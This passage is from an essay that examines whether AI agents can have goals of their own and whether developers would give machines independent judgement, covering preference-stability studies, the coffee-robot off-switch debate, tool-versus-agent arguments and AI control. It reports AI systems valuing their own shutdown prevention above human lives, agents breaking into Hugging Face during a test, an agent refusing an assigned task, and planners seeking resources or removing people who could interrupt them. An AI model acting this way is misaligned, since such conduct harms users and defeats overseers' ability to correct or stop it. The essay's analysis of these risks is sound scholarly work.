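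List, building on Dennett's intentional stance, holds that a system meets the conditions if the best explanation of its behaviour assumes that it does. Thermostats and chess computers fail this test because their behaviour can be explained just as well, and perhaps more simply, without attributing choices to them. An AI could pass if it were too complex for such explanations to be practical. This makes the result depend awkwardly on human knowledge. If researchers learned to explain a model's behaviour easily from its weights, the model might seem to lose its free will without having changed. List can reply that explanatory success is only evidence of a system's capacities. He offers this version of the view to readers who think Dennett's makes those capacities depend too much on the observer.

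Even if he is right, an AI could have free will in his sense without having goals of its own. His example of an AI that could take initiatives is a military drone that patrols a coast for long periods and responds flexibly to threats nobody listed in advance. The drone would choose and control its actions, but someone else would have given it the goal of guarding the coast.

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies the same three conditions to agents built on language models and concludes that they have "functional free will". According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, his two cases are Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft, and a fictional killer drone. Voyager is the better evidence, because a fictional drone can only illustrate the conditions. Voyager sets its own goals in the sense that it looks at its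 surroundings and possessions, proposes its next task and writes code to carry it out. But its developers had already prompted it to discover as many different things as possible, and its tasks served that aim. Martela claims that free will is one requirement for moral responsibility, not that it makes an AI morally responsible by itself. He also says that developers pass on their own moral convictions when they instruct an AI, which is close to Samuel's point.

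Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks what it takes for a machine to have a goal at all. He contrasts AlexNet, which labels photographs, with DQN, which learned to play Atari video games. In training, AlexNet received the correct label after each attempt, and its answer had no effect on which photograph came next. DQN received only the screen and the score, and each move changed what it received next. A move that earned no points might still be necessary for scoring later.

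DQN keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move it calculates an error:

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the program has just received, γ is a number that discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the program's estimate for the best move in the new situation. Suppose the program plays a game in which it must pick up a key, which scores nothing, and then open a door, which scores 10 and ends the game. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program changes each estimate by half the error. In the first game, picking up the key produces no error, while opening the door produces an error of 10 and raises the door's estimate to 5. In the second game, picking up the key produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the key's estimate rises to 2.25, and the program now assigns value to the key because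 of what it leads to.

For Butlin, an agent is a system that has learned to do things because of their contribution to later results, and its goal belongs to the system as a whole, unlike the function of a heart, which belongs to a part of an animal. On his account, AlexNet is not an agent, and neither is a language model that has only learned to predict the next word, since its predictions in training never affected what it read next. A system that merely copied DQN's moves from examples would not be an agent either, even if it played identically, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the distinction to predict behaviour. Current coding agents are more plausibly agents than the text predictors of 2022, because developers now also train them on tasks with many steps using reinforcement learning, the kind of training DQN had. A later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*,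 goes further and argues that systems which look ahead with a model of their environment can act for reasons.

Butlin and Mele both use history, but to answer different questions. DQN's training explains why it has the goal of a high score. But the programmers decided that the score would count as reward, and DQN could no more reject it than Beth could reject philosophy.

Some critics think this account leaves out something essential, which is consciousness. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes functional autonomy, which a machine without experiences could have, from autonomy that involves consciousness. It cites research in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they presumed the robots were conscious. That is evidence about the ordinary concept of free will, which could be mistaken. A better reason to require consciousness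 is that having a goal of one's own involves caring about it, and it is unclear how anything could matter to a system that feels nothing. List replies that it is clearer to keep free will and consciousness separate, since a system could make choices without experiences or have experiences without choosing anything. Separating them is sensible if the issue is what a machine will do, but the critics are right that his three conditions do not measure whether the outcome matters to the machine.

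### Testing whether models have stable preferences

Philosophers on both sides often assume that a language model has definite preferences, and researchers have begun to check. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes and asked which outcome each model preferred. They then fitted a score to each outcome with a formula that psychologists use for human choices:

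P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Here μ is the average value a model seems to place on an outcome, σ measures how much that value varies from one choice to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If A's average is one unit above B's and both have a σ of 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time. The formula fits badly when choices contradict one another, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

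Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function fitted language models' preferences well, and fitted those of larger models better. The preferences also remained consistent when the researchers translated the prompts into seven languages, reworded them, relabelled the options or added irrelevant text at the start. They concluded that language models develop coherent value systems as they get larger, and that these systems include rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another.

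Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, objected that none of those changes altered the model's task. They asked five models, from a small Llama to Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between two outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no task. The model could reason for a few hundred words before choosing A or B. The fifty outcomes covered money, human and animal lives, world events and the fate of AI systems, and formed 1,225 pairs. Each model judged every pair ten times in each order in each of the five contexts, making 122,500 choices.

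The broad order of outcomes changed little between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. This fits an earlier finding by Mazeika and colleagues that different models agree in ranking saving lives above receiving money, and money above debt. But on average about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the exchange rates between outcomes varied much more than the broad order. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life nearly doubled from one context to another.

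Some of the outcomes concerned the model itself, such as stopping its shutdown or an edit to its values. Three of the five models ranked these outcomes in the same order relative to each other in every context, but their positions among all 50 outcomes shifted. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when the task was a video blog, and for none in the other contexts. Testing only one context could therefore have given either an alarming or a reassuring result.

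In a companion experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked models which of two countries had, for example, "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Changing the context significantly changed the models' choices in 37% of comparisons. In the one model the researchers checked for ordinary noise, rewording significantly changed the choices in 10% of comparisons, and changing the randomness setting did in 5%.

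Other experiments found a cruder instability. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models by offering each a short-term and a long-term option, then listing the same options in the opposite order. For horizons of one to five years, several model families changed their answer more often than they kept it. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the general principles that models endorsed with their choices in specific situations. GPT and Gemini shifted noticeably when details changed. Claude stayed neutral on 84% of the general questions even when the prompt demanded a choice, so it rarely stated a principle that could be compared with its choices.

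Trhlik and colleagues did not test why the answers changed, so their results don't show that models have no real preferences. A model asked for a Reddit post may be predicting what a Reddit user would write, much as a speechwriter argues for different policies under different employers. It might have steady preferences that its answers don't reveal, or no preferences at all. The study was also limited to English, five models and writing tasks. Every choice was hypothetical, with no real lives or money at stake, so the results may be a poor guide to what an agent does with a real file system.

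People are inconsistent too. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked volunteers to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a gamble. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the certain one. Nobody concludes from this that the volunteers had no goals of their own. Some persistence seems necessary, because a goal that vanished whenever someone swapped the order of two options could hardly guide a life or a project. The evidence suggests that models' goals are persistent enough for very broad priorities but not for exact trade-offs.

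Preferences that stayed the same in every context and language would support List's first condition, that the system has goals to act on. But even a thermostat set to 20 degrees has a stable target, and stability would not show whose goals they were. Thorough training by a developer would produce the same consistency, and Beth's devotion to philosophy is extremely stable without that making it her own.

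Evidence of ownership would have to come from a different experiment. Researchers could give an agent a good argument against something it was trained to pursue, and a bad argument of the same length and tone, then observe how it acts in later tasks where neither argument comes up. If only the good argument changed its conduct, and the change lasted, the agent would be doing some of what Maria does when she reconsiders medicine. A critic could still say that developers had trained it to respond to good arguments, but the parity objection would apply again, because teachers train children to do the same.

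### The four test cases

| Case | Kant | Frankfurt | Historical accounts | Biological account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it has no principles | No, it has a setting and no attitude to it | No goal on Butlin's test, because it has learned nothing | No |
| Route planner | No, it cannot ask why speed matters | No, it ranks roads but not its reasons for choosing them | No goal on Butlin's test, because it only searches a map that people supplied | No |
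| Draughts program | No, it cannot question winning | A wanton at most | Plausibly a goal on Butlin's test, but one it can neither assess nor drop | No |
| Coding agent | Unclear, since it can state principles but they may not govern what it does | Unclear, since it can write about its own preferences but the words may not reflect them | Plausibly goals on Butlin's test, and on Mele's it matters whether it could shed them | No |

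The accounts agree about the thermostat and the route planner, but Butlin and List differ on the draughts program. List would treat it like his chess computer, while Butlin would count it because it learned to value positions for what they led to. Neither view makes winning the program's own goal, and Samuel's verdict on machine intentions still looks right for that program.

The question is open only for the coding agent, and only on some accounts. On the biological account, the answer is a firm "no", because the agent does not build or sustain itself and runs on hardware that people power and repair. That answer does not depend on the agent's behaviour, so it would be the same for an agent that did as it was told and for one that refused to tidy a folder and spent the night on a project nobody had asked for.

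## Why some say no one would give machines independent judgement

Step 3 of the argument is that no one would deliberately give a machine independent judgement, because the result would be a terrible product. A coding agent with its own judgement might, for example, refuse to tidy a folder and spend the night on its own project. Some well-known scientists defend this step. They tend to argue that building such a machine would be stupid, and that anyone clever enough to do it would know better.

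### From Johnson and Kobler to Pinker

In November 1962, the engineer David Johnson and the psychologist Arthur Kobler published a warning in *Science* about the misuse of computers. History of Information's *The Man-Computer Relationship* reproduces its opening and conclusions. Johnson and Kobler accepted that computers would spread and thought they should. They worried that people hand a decision to a computer when they feel unsure of themselves and want a neat answer, then accept the answer because an "aura of respectability surrounds a computer output". They argued that until people could say more precisely what they wanted from the machines, no mechanised system should act on human affairs unless a person had considered its output first.

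Two years later, Burck reported in *Fortune* that some computer people complained "wryly" that Johnson and Kobler were assuming computer owners "are vastly stupid, or possess a will to self-destruction". Burck also found the warnings one-sided because they came from supposition, not experience, though he thought only fools would ignore them. He added that smarter competitors would easily beat a company that left its judgement to a machine.

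The warning describes sensible people, short of time, who trust a tidy answer more than their own doubts, so the complaint that it depends on stupid owners was a little unfair. Johnson and Kobler also cited a recent speech by the president of the National Machine Accountants Association, who predicted that machines would soon make 80 to 90 percent of executive decisions in American industry. The forecast was far too bold, but it shows that at least one prominent person in the business expected people to hand such decisions to machines.

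The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker gives the best-known modern version of the complaint. In emails that Hanania published in *pinker on alignment and intelligence*, he wrote that only a "hypothetical clueless engineer" could think it natural to build an AI with the goal of maximising its power. He sets out the full argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his essay for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. He says that being smart is different from wanting something. In his view, human intelligence comes with a desire to dominate because natural selection is competitive, and nothing similar has shaped machines.

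Pinker also thinks the story of a machine wrecking the world in pursuit of a badly chosen goal is self-refuting. It requires people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI yet "so idiotic that they would give it control of the universe" without testing it, and a machine brilliant enough to rewire human brains yet unable to understand what people meant. As for a malevolent, tamper-proof Doomsday Computer, he advises, "Don't build one." In a passage reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls a machine that pursued one goal and ignored all others "artificially stupid" and unlike anything an advanced society would "ever invent and empower".

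Pinker wrote in the 2019 essay that AI succeeded only at tasks that needed no stepwise or abstract reasoning, but coding agents now do such reasoning daily. The blogger Scott Alexander complains, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that Pinker has found further progress implausible at each new generation of models. Pinker's claim about builders doesn't depend on that forecast, though. He still holds his general position, and in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) he accepts that the dangers of AI are real but warns that "doomerism" may do more harm than good.

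### The coffee robot

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They argued that intelligence supplies the means to achieve goals, not the goals themselves, and that AI has no survival instinct because it never had to evolve one. Even if armies of robots fought a third world war, they wrote, the robots would "remain under our command".

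In 2019 the article set off a public argument among leading researchers, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the robot would necessarily press the button, although nobody had given it a desire for power.

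Let the coffee be worth 1, and let p be the chance that the person switches the robot off first. The expected value is 1 − p if the robot leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better for any p above zero.

LeCun's answer was to put a safeguard into the objective. If the objective subtracts c for pressing the button, then pressing earns 1 − c, and the robot leaves the person alone whenever c is larger than p, the risk of being switched off. With a 1% risk, a penalty of 0.02 would be enough. LeCun thought that one "would have to be unbelievably stupid" to leave such terms out of a very powerful machine. Cars without brakes would kill people too, he said, but "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He also thought it would be rather incompetent not to include a way of adding new terms later.

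Both men's calculations are correct. A penalty prevents a harm that the designers thought to list, but Russell was worried about the harms they leave out. In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes Russell's general point that when an objective depends on only some of the things a system can change, the system will often set the others to extreme values. Zador unintentionally gave an example when he suggested that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone because it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

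LeCun then mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point. Capable engineers had, for ordinary reasons, put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun could fairly answer that Facebook noticed and changed the objective, as he had said competent designers would. The episode is therefore evidence against the claim that no one would be so stupid, but it supports his fallback claim that people correct such mistakes.

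The example of brakes supports LeCun's argument less than it seems to. Perez notes that in 1893 Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes, which let the driver slow the whole train. Before that, many American freight trains relied on brakemen who set the brakes car by car. The people running the railroads were not fools, but it still took a law to make them all fit continuous brakes.

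### Danger, customers, liability and tests

Some people say no one would be stupid enough to give machines independent judgement. A sensible developer might hold back because the danger is obvious, customers want control, the maker would have to pay for any harm, and tests would reveal problems before release.

Even an obvious danger deters only the people who see it, and LeCun and Russell, who are among the most accomplished researchers in the field, could not agree on whether the coffee robot illustrated a serious risk. After the Hugging Face break-in, Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that the threat of AI wiping out humanity is "a made-up risk", and likened it to hostile aliens landing tomorrow. A sceptic can consistently believe that the risk is small because builders will be careful, but a builder who hears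 only that the risk is small has less reason to be careful. The danger in giving a machine discretion over a task as ordinary as tidying a folder is also harder to see than the danger in a machine with its own projects.

Customers want machines that serve them. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a critical survey of sceptics' arguments, quotes Alexander Kruel's argument that each new AI must be better than its rivals at understanding and doing what people mean, or it will fail in the laboratory or in the market. Yampolskiy replies that "better" need not mean good, as most existing software shows. Kruel's argument is still a strong reason to doubt that anyone will sell a machine with its own ends. It is a weak reason to expect that machines will be given little discretion, because people who want to control the result may not want to control every step. Anthropic's figures show, for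 example, that experienced users of Claude Code turn off the approval step about twice as often as new users.

Liability also deters, but unevenly. Air Canada had to pay for what its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, but Yampolskiy points out that people who install software usually have to accept terms in which the developer disclaims all responsibility. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell identified a further difficulty, which he called the judgment-proof problem, that nobody can pay more than they have. Suppose a company worth $1 billion can take a shortcut with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $10 million. If the shortcut saves it $20 million, an owner who thinks only of profit will take it. Public rules could fill the gap, but few do so far. Perez surveyed forty instruments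 of AI governance in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system.

Pinker's best reason is testing. He notes that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents in advanced societies have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. In 2015, in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, he expected AI to develop slowly enough for the same process to work, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". This safety record is the main reason to take his optimism seriously. But by his own account, governments and engineers achieved it by learning from statistics on accidents that had already happened. LeCun also expected mistakes, and recalled that early jetliners lost wings. Learning from accidents works well when each accident is small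 enough to survive and someone acts on it. Perez had two language models classify about 1,200 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of them nobody stopped the system. In some of those cases there may have been nothing left to stop, but the figure doesn't suggest that people intervene quickly.

An agent with a perfect test record may still fail often when used at scale. Suppose it completes 1,000 realistic tasks without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, it would still have about a 5% chance of doing so, since 0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05. The developer can't confidently rule out that rate, which would mean 3,000 failures a day at a million tasks a day. This also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. Tests can also cause harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one, and according to Perez, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days after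 Hugging Face had stopped it.

A defender can answer that developers do act on what they find, as OpenAI did when it suspended its model for long tasks. This is roughly the process Pinker describes, although the model had already posted to a public website.

### What "no one" has to cover

Step 3 is a claim about every developer, including the careless ones. Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher who took part in the 2019 debate, asked how anybody could guarantee "that no single human will act stupidly". He thought greed was a more likely cause than stupidity.

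Suppose that 50 developers are able to build a machine with dangerous independence, and that each has a 2% chance of doing so. The chance that all 50 refrain is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that knowing one developer's choice tells you nothing about the others'. Other assumptions give very different answers.

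| Assumption | Chance that at least one developer does it |
|---|---|
| 50 developers, 2% each, independent | 64% |
| 5 developers, 2% each, independent | 10% |
| 50 developers, 2% each, all responding to one shared temptation | 10% |
| 50 developers, 2% each, all making the same choice | 2% |
| 50 developers, 0.02% each, independent | 1% |

The shared temptation case assumes a 10% chance that somebody publishes a cheap method which makes independent machines attractive. If that happens, each developer has a 20% chance of using it; otherwise, none of them builds such a machine. Each developer's overall chance is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of them builds such a machine drops from 64% to 10%. Real developers share methods, investors, staff and laws, so their choices are surely linked, and 64% is probably too high for a true individual chance of 2%. However, the individual chance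 may not stay at 2% if one developer's example puts pressure on the others. The last row gives the standard that step 3 has to meet. To keep the total at 1%, each of 50 independent developers could have only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of going ahead.

LeCun thinks the number of developers is small because the problem is too big for one person. In remarks reported by the entertainment site AIPT, he called it preposterous that one man could build a conscious machine alone, as in the film *Ex Machina*. That would favour something like the second row, and a large organisation also has more people who might object. But giving a finished model more independence takes far fewer resources than building it. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run those models as agents with no approval step.

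LeCun has also relied on multiplying probabilities. In a 2016 post that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that a robot takeover would need "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes", together with no regard for safety. If a disaster takes five independent mistakes, and a project has a 10% chance of making each one, the chance of all five is 1 in 100,000. But a team that skips one check in a hurry will probably skip others. Suppose one project in ten is rushed, and each mistake has a 60% chance in a rushed project and about a 4% chance elsewhere. The average chance of each mistake is still about 10%, but the chance that a given project makes all five rises to about 1 in 130. LeCun's argument relies on mistakes being independent, as his critics' argument relies on developers being independent, and neither assumption is safe.

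His last argument is that one bad machine need not matter, because people could build a second machine solely to neutralise it, and he expected the specialist to win. The Hugging Face case gives him some support. The company's own security team and agents detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from, though only after the attackers had got in. In his summary of the debate, Bengio added what he took to be Russell's view, that a defensive machine carries weapons and its designers can get its objective wrong too.

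### Grants that add up

A manager who would never give a machine wide powers all at once may still give them one at a time. For example, an office might let an agent read incoming mail, then a few months later let it draft replies, and then send the routine ones. The accounts department, which had no part in those decisions, might then let it pay invoices under $500. Each permission is sensible, but nobody approved the combination, which lets a stranger persuade the agent by email to pay a false invoice.

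In the office, the danger comes from a combination of powers. In other cases, small risks add up. Suppose each of twenty grants of power raises the yearly chance of serious harm by half a percentage point. Twenty reviewers can each accept that small increase and leave the organisation with a 10% risk that all of them would have refused. Power can also shift without any grant, when people who are meant to check a machine's output gradually stop reading it. Johnson and Kobler described this in 1962, and it seems to have happened in the courts that came to treat a COMPAS score as the whole basis of a decision.

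Pinker recommends small steps because they let engineers find faults while they are still easy to fix. He is right when the harm shows up before the next step and someone can undo the last one. The office would learn little from a trial month in which no fraudster happened to write. It could protect itself better by reviewing all the agent's powers together once or twice a year, as though granting them from scratch, and it could do this while still taking small steps. Small steps are a problem for step 3 of the argument because they can lead to an outcome that no one would have agreed to.

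### People who would do it on purpose

A few people want machines to succeed humanity. Yampolskiy cites the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who argued that people should make room for superintelligent beings, and adds that most researchers do not realise that anyone holds this view. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, that people should prepare for power to pass to machines and should not fear it. The prospect of machines taking over, which is supposed to deter every developer, gives people with this view a reason to go ahead.

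Others will do it as a joke or out of curiosity. In April 2023, an anonymous user set up an agent called ChaosGPT, told it to destroy humanity, and ran it in a mode that let it act without approval. It searched the web for powerful weapons, posted some messages on Twitter and achieved nothing. The goal came from the user, so the agent had no ends of its own. But the case shows that someone was foolish enough to give a machine a terrible objective and leave it to work alone.

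The defenders' best reply is that such people are rare and lack the means. The user behind ChaosGPT had only a weak model, and an open enthusiast for human extinction would struggle to raise billions of dollars. In his talk, Sutton was arguing about the long run, not planning a product. These points are reassuring only as long as dangerous capabilities remain expensive.

### Judgement by design

Pinker's reassurance depends on machines that exercise discretion. He writes that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an add-on that engineers might forget to install, and that the same goes for reading a speaker's intentions in context. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who sided largely with LeCun in 2019, wanted the coffee robot to understand that coffee is not worth a human life. A machine that balances goals and works out the purpose of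 a request is deciding cases by its own assessment. These defenders of step 3 must therefore use "independent judgement" to mean having goals of one's own, since they expect any competent engineer to provide discretion.

Engineers give machines independent judgement because rules cannot settle every case in advance. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gives the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but the lawmakers, who could not foresee every case, may never have thought about an electric toy car. Until one comes up, they have not decided whether peace in the park matters more to them than the children's fun. Extra rules help only up to a point. If thirty yes-or-no facts could affect a decision, they can combine in more than a billion ways, so each rule has to cover many situations that nobody considered. A rule that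 the machine must stop and ask about anything unforeseen is often wise, but it runs into Kant's regress, because the machine needs judgement to recognise the unforeseen case.

In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026 and uses in training, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing rules. The company acknowledges that rules are more predictable and transparent and make a model harder to manipulate, but argues that they cannot anticipate every situation and can defeat their own purpose when followed rigidly. It also worries that a model may learn bad habits from a rule that fits badly. For example, a model required to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses their feelings, even when this is no use to the person, may learn more generally to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs.

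The constitution also limits this discretion. Claude must follow a short list of hard constraints regardless of any argument against them, including a ban on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other ethical values. Claude may decline a task it considers wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but it may not deceive people, sabotage the work or resist shutdown and retraining. Anthropic intends to extend Claude's autonomy in small steps as trust grows, so it matters whether anyone reviews how much autonomy those steps add up to.

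OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave, relies more on authority. Under its chain of command, OpenAI's rules override the instructions of developers who build products on the model, and developers' instructions override those of users. For agents, a 2025 revision adds an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers the sub-goals an agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the points at which it must pause for approval. Within that scope the model has discretion, because it has to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter. But it may pursue only goals that its instructions imply, and OpenAI explicitly bars it from adopting others for their own sake, such as preserving itself or accumulating resources.

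Both documents describe the conduct that a company wants, and training may not produce it, as the GitHub case showed.

Reuth Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, thinks machines that work alongside people are still too obedient, because most of them follow an instruction even when doing so is unsafe. She offers the guide dog as a better model. If a blind handler tells the dog to go forward but the dog sees a car coming, it stays where it is. Trainers deliberately teach this behaviour, which they call intelligent disobedience. They can't list every hazard in a city, so the dog has to judge. It should also refuse on fairly slight evidence, since a needless stop delays the handler by only a few seconds. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a delay, the dog is right to refuse whenever the chance of a collision is above 1 in 10,000.

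The dog's discretion is narrow, however. It can refuse to cross the road, but the handler decides where they are going, and a dog that chose its own destination would fail its training. Refusal is also a less reliable safeguard in a machine than in a dog. An agent that stopped halfway through moving a company's payroll to a new system might do more damage than one that finished the job. A machine that disobeyed an order to shut down would be using its freedom to refuse against the people it was meant to protect. For this reason, Anthropic allows Claude to refuse a task but not to resist shutdown.

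These all grant discretion, which is enough to make step 3 false in the weak sense. In the strong sense, it remains true of OpenAI's stated policy, but Anthropic's is harder to classify. Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude that everyone's character comes from somewhere, which is the parity objection in brief. It also hopes that Claude's actions and attitudes can be a coherent expression of what Claude is, and one that Claude endorses, which is close to Frankfurt's test for having a goal of one's own. Mele would point out that Anthropic chose the values it hopes Claude will endorse, much as the dean chose Beth's, so Claude's endorsement might still not make them its own. But Anthropic is trying to achieve something that, according to step 3, no one would want.

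## Whether a capable machine can be kept as an adviser

Anthropic and OpenAI build machines that act, then limit what the machines may do. A more cautious developer could build machines that only give advice. If advisers were nearly as useful as agents, nobody would have much reason to let a machine act on its own assessment, and step 3 of the argument would be easier to believe.

### Karnofsky's definition

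In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted to make future AI "friendly". *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces one of his complaints, that the institute assumed any highly capable AI would be an agent. He thought it could be a tool, and he defined the two by the steps in their programs.

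| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calculate which action A would maximise P, given the data D | Display A, its likely results and other actions that score well |
| Agent | The same calculation | Carry out A |

P stands for whatever the programmer wants more of. If the programmer can write step 1 separately, either version of step 2 can follow it. Karnofsky believed that almost all existing software allowed this.

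Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the result can change the settings and look at another. Nothing in this process directs the program to get the driver to take the route, so deceiving the driver would serve no purpose. The program may misinterpret a request and rank the wrong route first, but that is an ordinary error. Karnofsky contrasted this with an "oracle", a machine that has goals but is confined to answering questions.

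He concluded that a tool should be the "default picture" of how very capable AI would work. One objection was that a tool might need more data to score its options, and that collecting data is itself a kind of action. He answered that the tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend what people should collect. They could later let it skip particular reviews that had proved unnecessary. Dropping reviews this way is sensible, but the office in the earlier example did the same and ended up with an agent that paid false invoices.

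Today's agents meet half of Karnofsky's definition, since a developer can set the software around the model to display a command instead of running it. But he also wanted the display to make the machine's reasoning transparent. A route planner such as Google Maps has a score for every road it evaluates. A language model usually has no comparable record, and its explanations of its own reasoning are unreliable. Karnofsky accepted that some kinds of AI, such as a black-box copy of a human mind, might have no tool mode. Language models fall somewhere between such a copy and Google Maps.

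### Yudkowsky on the search for plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that searching for a good plan is already the hard and risky part, and that an adviser has to do this search just as an agent does.

Karnofsky had sketched a program that examines every possible action and reports the best. No real planner can do that, since twelve steps with ten choices at each step allow a trillion possible plans. Yudkowsky said he would start a route planner with A*, a standard method that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which roads to explore first. A faster variant relies more heavily on the estimate and guarantees only that the route will take no more than a known multiple of the best route's time. If that multiple is 1.5 and the best route takes 40 minutes, the driver may get one that takes an hour.

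Harder problems require more searching for a solution. According to Yudkowsky, researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. An adviser that improves on humanity's best solutions would have to do original research and write its own programs, so its recommendations would depend on how it searches as well as on the goal it received. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that software that manages its own search might plan to acquire more computers, or to get rid of people who could interrupt it, before it has produced an answer.

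Karnofsky's safeguard was the person reading the answer, but Yudkowsky doubted that people could check very good plans. If someone asked why the chess computer Deep Blue picked a pawn move, the true answer would be a tree of billions of positions. A planning program might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could work out unaided whether the protein would fold as predicted.

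People can often test a plan they can't understand, though. A laboratory could make the protein and try it on cells before giving it to a patient. But no laboratory can test a plan to reorganise a country's banks.

Designers could require the adviser to give explanations that people understand, but they would then have to specify what counts as a good explanation. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program reports that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the report accurate and removes the disease at no cost. If the designers instead score the adviser by how well things turn out, it may tell people useful falsehoods. In both cases, the problem is that the adviser chooses its words for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky presented these as possible failures and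 did not claim that any particular one was certain.

### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has written widely on AI safety, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that good advice might lead people to give up the arrangement. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available.
2. The best plan uses those resources as effectively as possible.
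3. The tool is itself one of the resources, and perhaps the most capable.
4. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

This need not be explicit in the plan, which might just have people consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

Despite the title, the argument doesn't depend on a tool wanting anything. Suppose the owner of a small shop asks a chatbot how to answer customers' emails overnight. Connecting an AI model to the mailbox is an obvious suggestion, and might be good advice.

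In the discussion below the post, a critic objected that a tool told to do something and stop will stop, and that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan that would turn it into an agent. He is right about a planner with unrestricted options. Google Maps can't suggest such a plan because its options are all roads. A designer can therefore prevent the problem by restricting the options, though this makes the adviser less general. The shopkeeper can also reject the plan. Armstrong acknowledged that his argument certainly works in a toy example, and that working out how far it extends to real systems was a much longer project.

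Another commenter raised the problem of small grants of power that add up, which arises even if the tool never recommends itself.

### Gwern's proof and its assumptions

Gwern argues that agents will beat tools both economically, because waiting for people is slow and expensive, and in intelligence. For intelligence he gives what he calls a "trivial proof". An agent can always choose to do nothing but communicate, so it can do whatever a tool can. Where actions don't help, it can behave like a tool and do equally well, and where they do help, it can do better. If T is the set of things a tool can say, X is the set of further actions open to an agent, and V(a) is the value of choosing a, then:

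max V(a) over T and X together ≥ max V(a) over T alone

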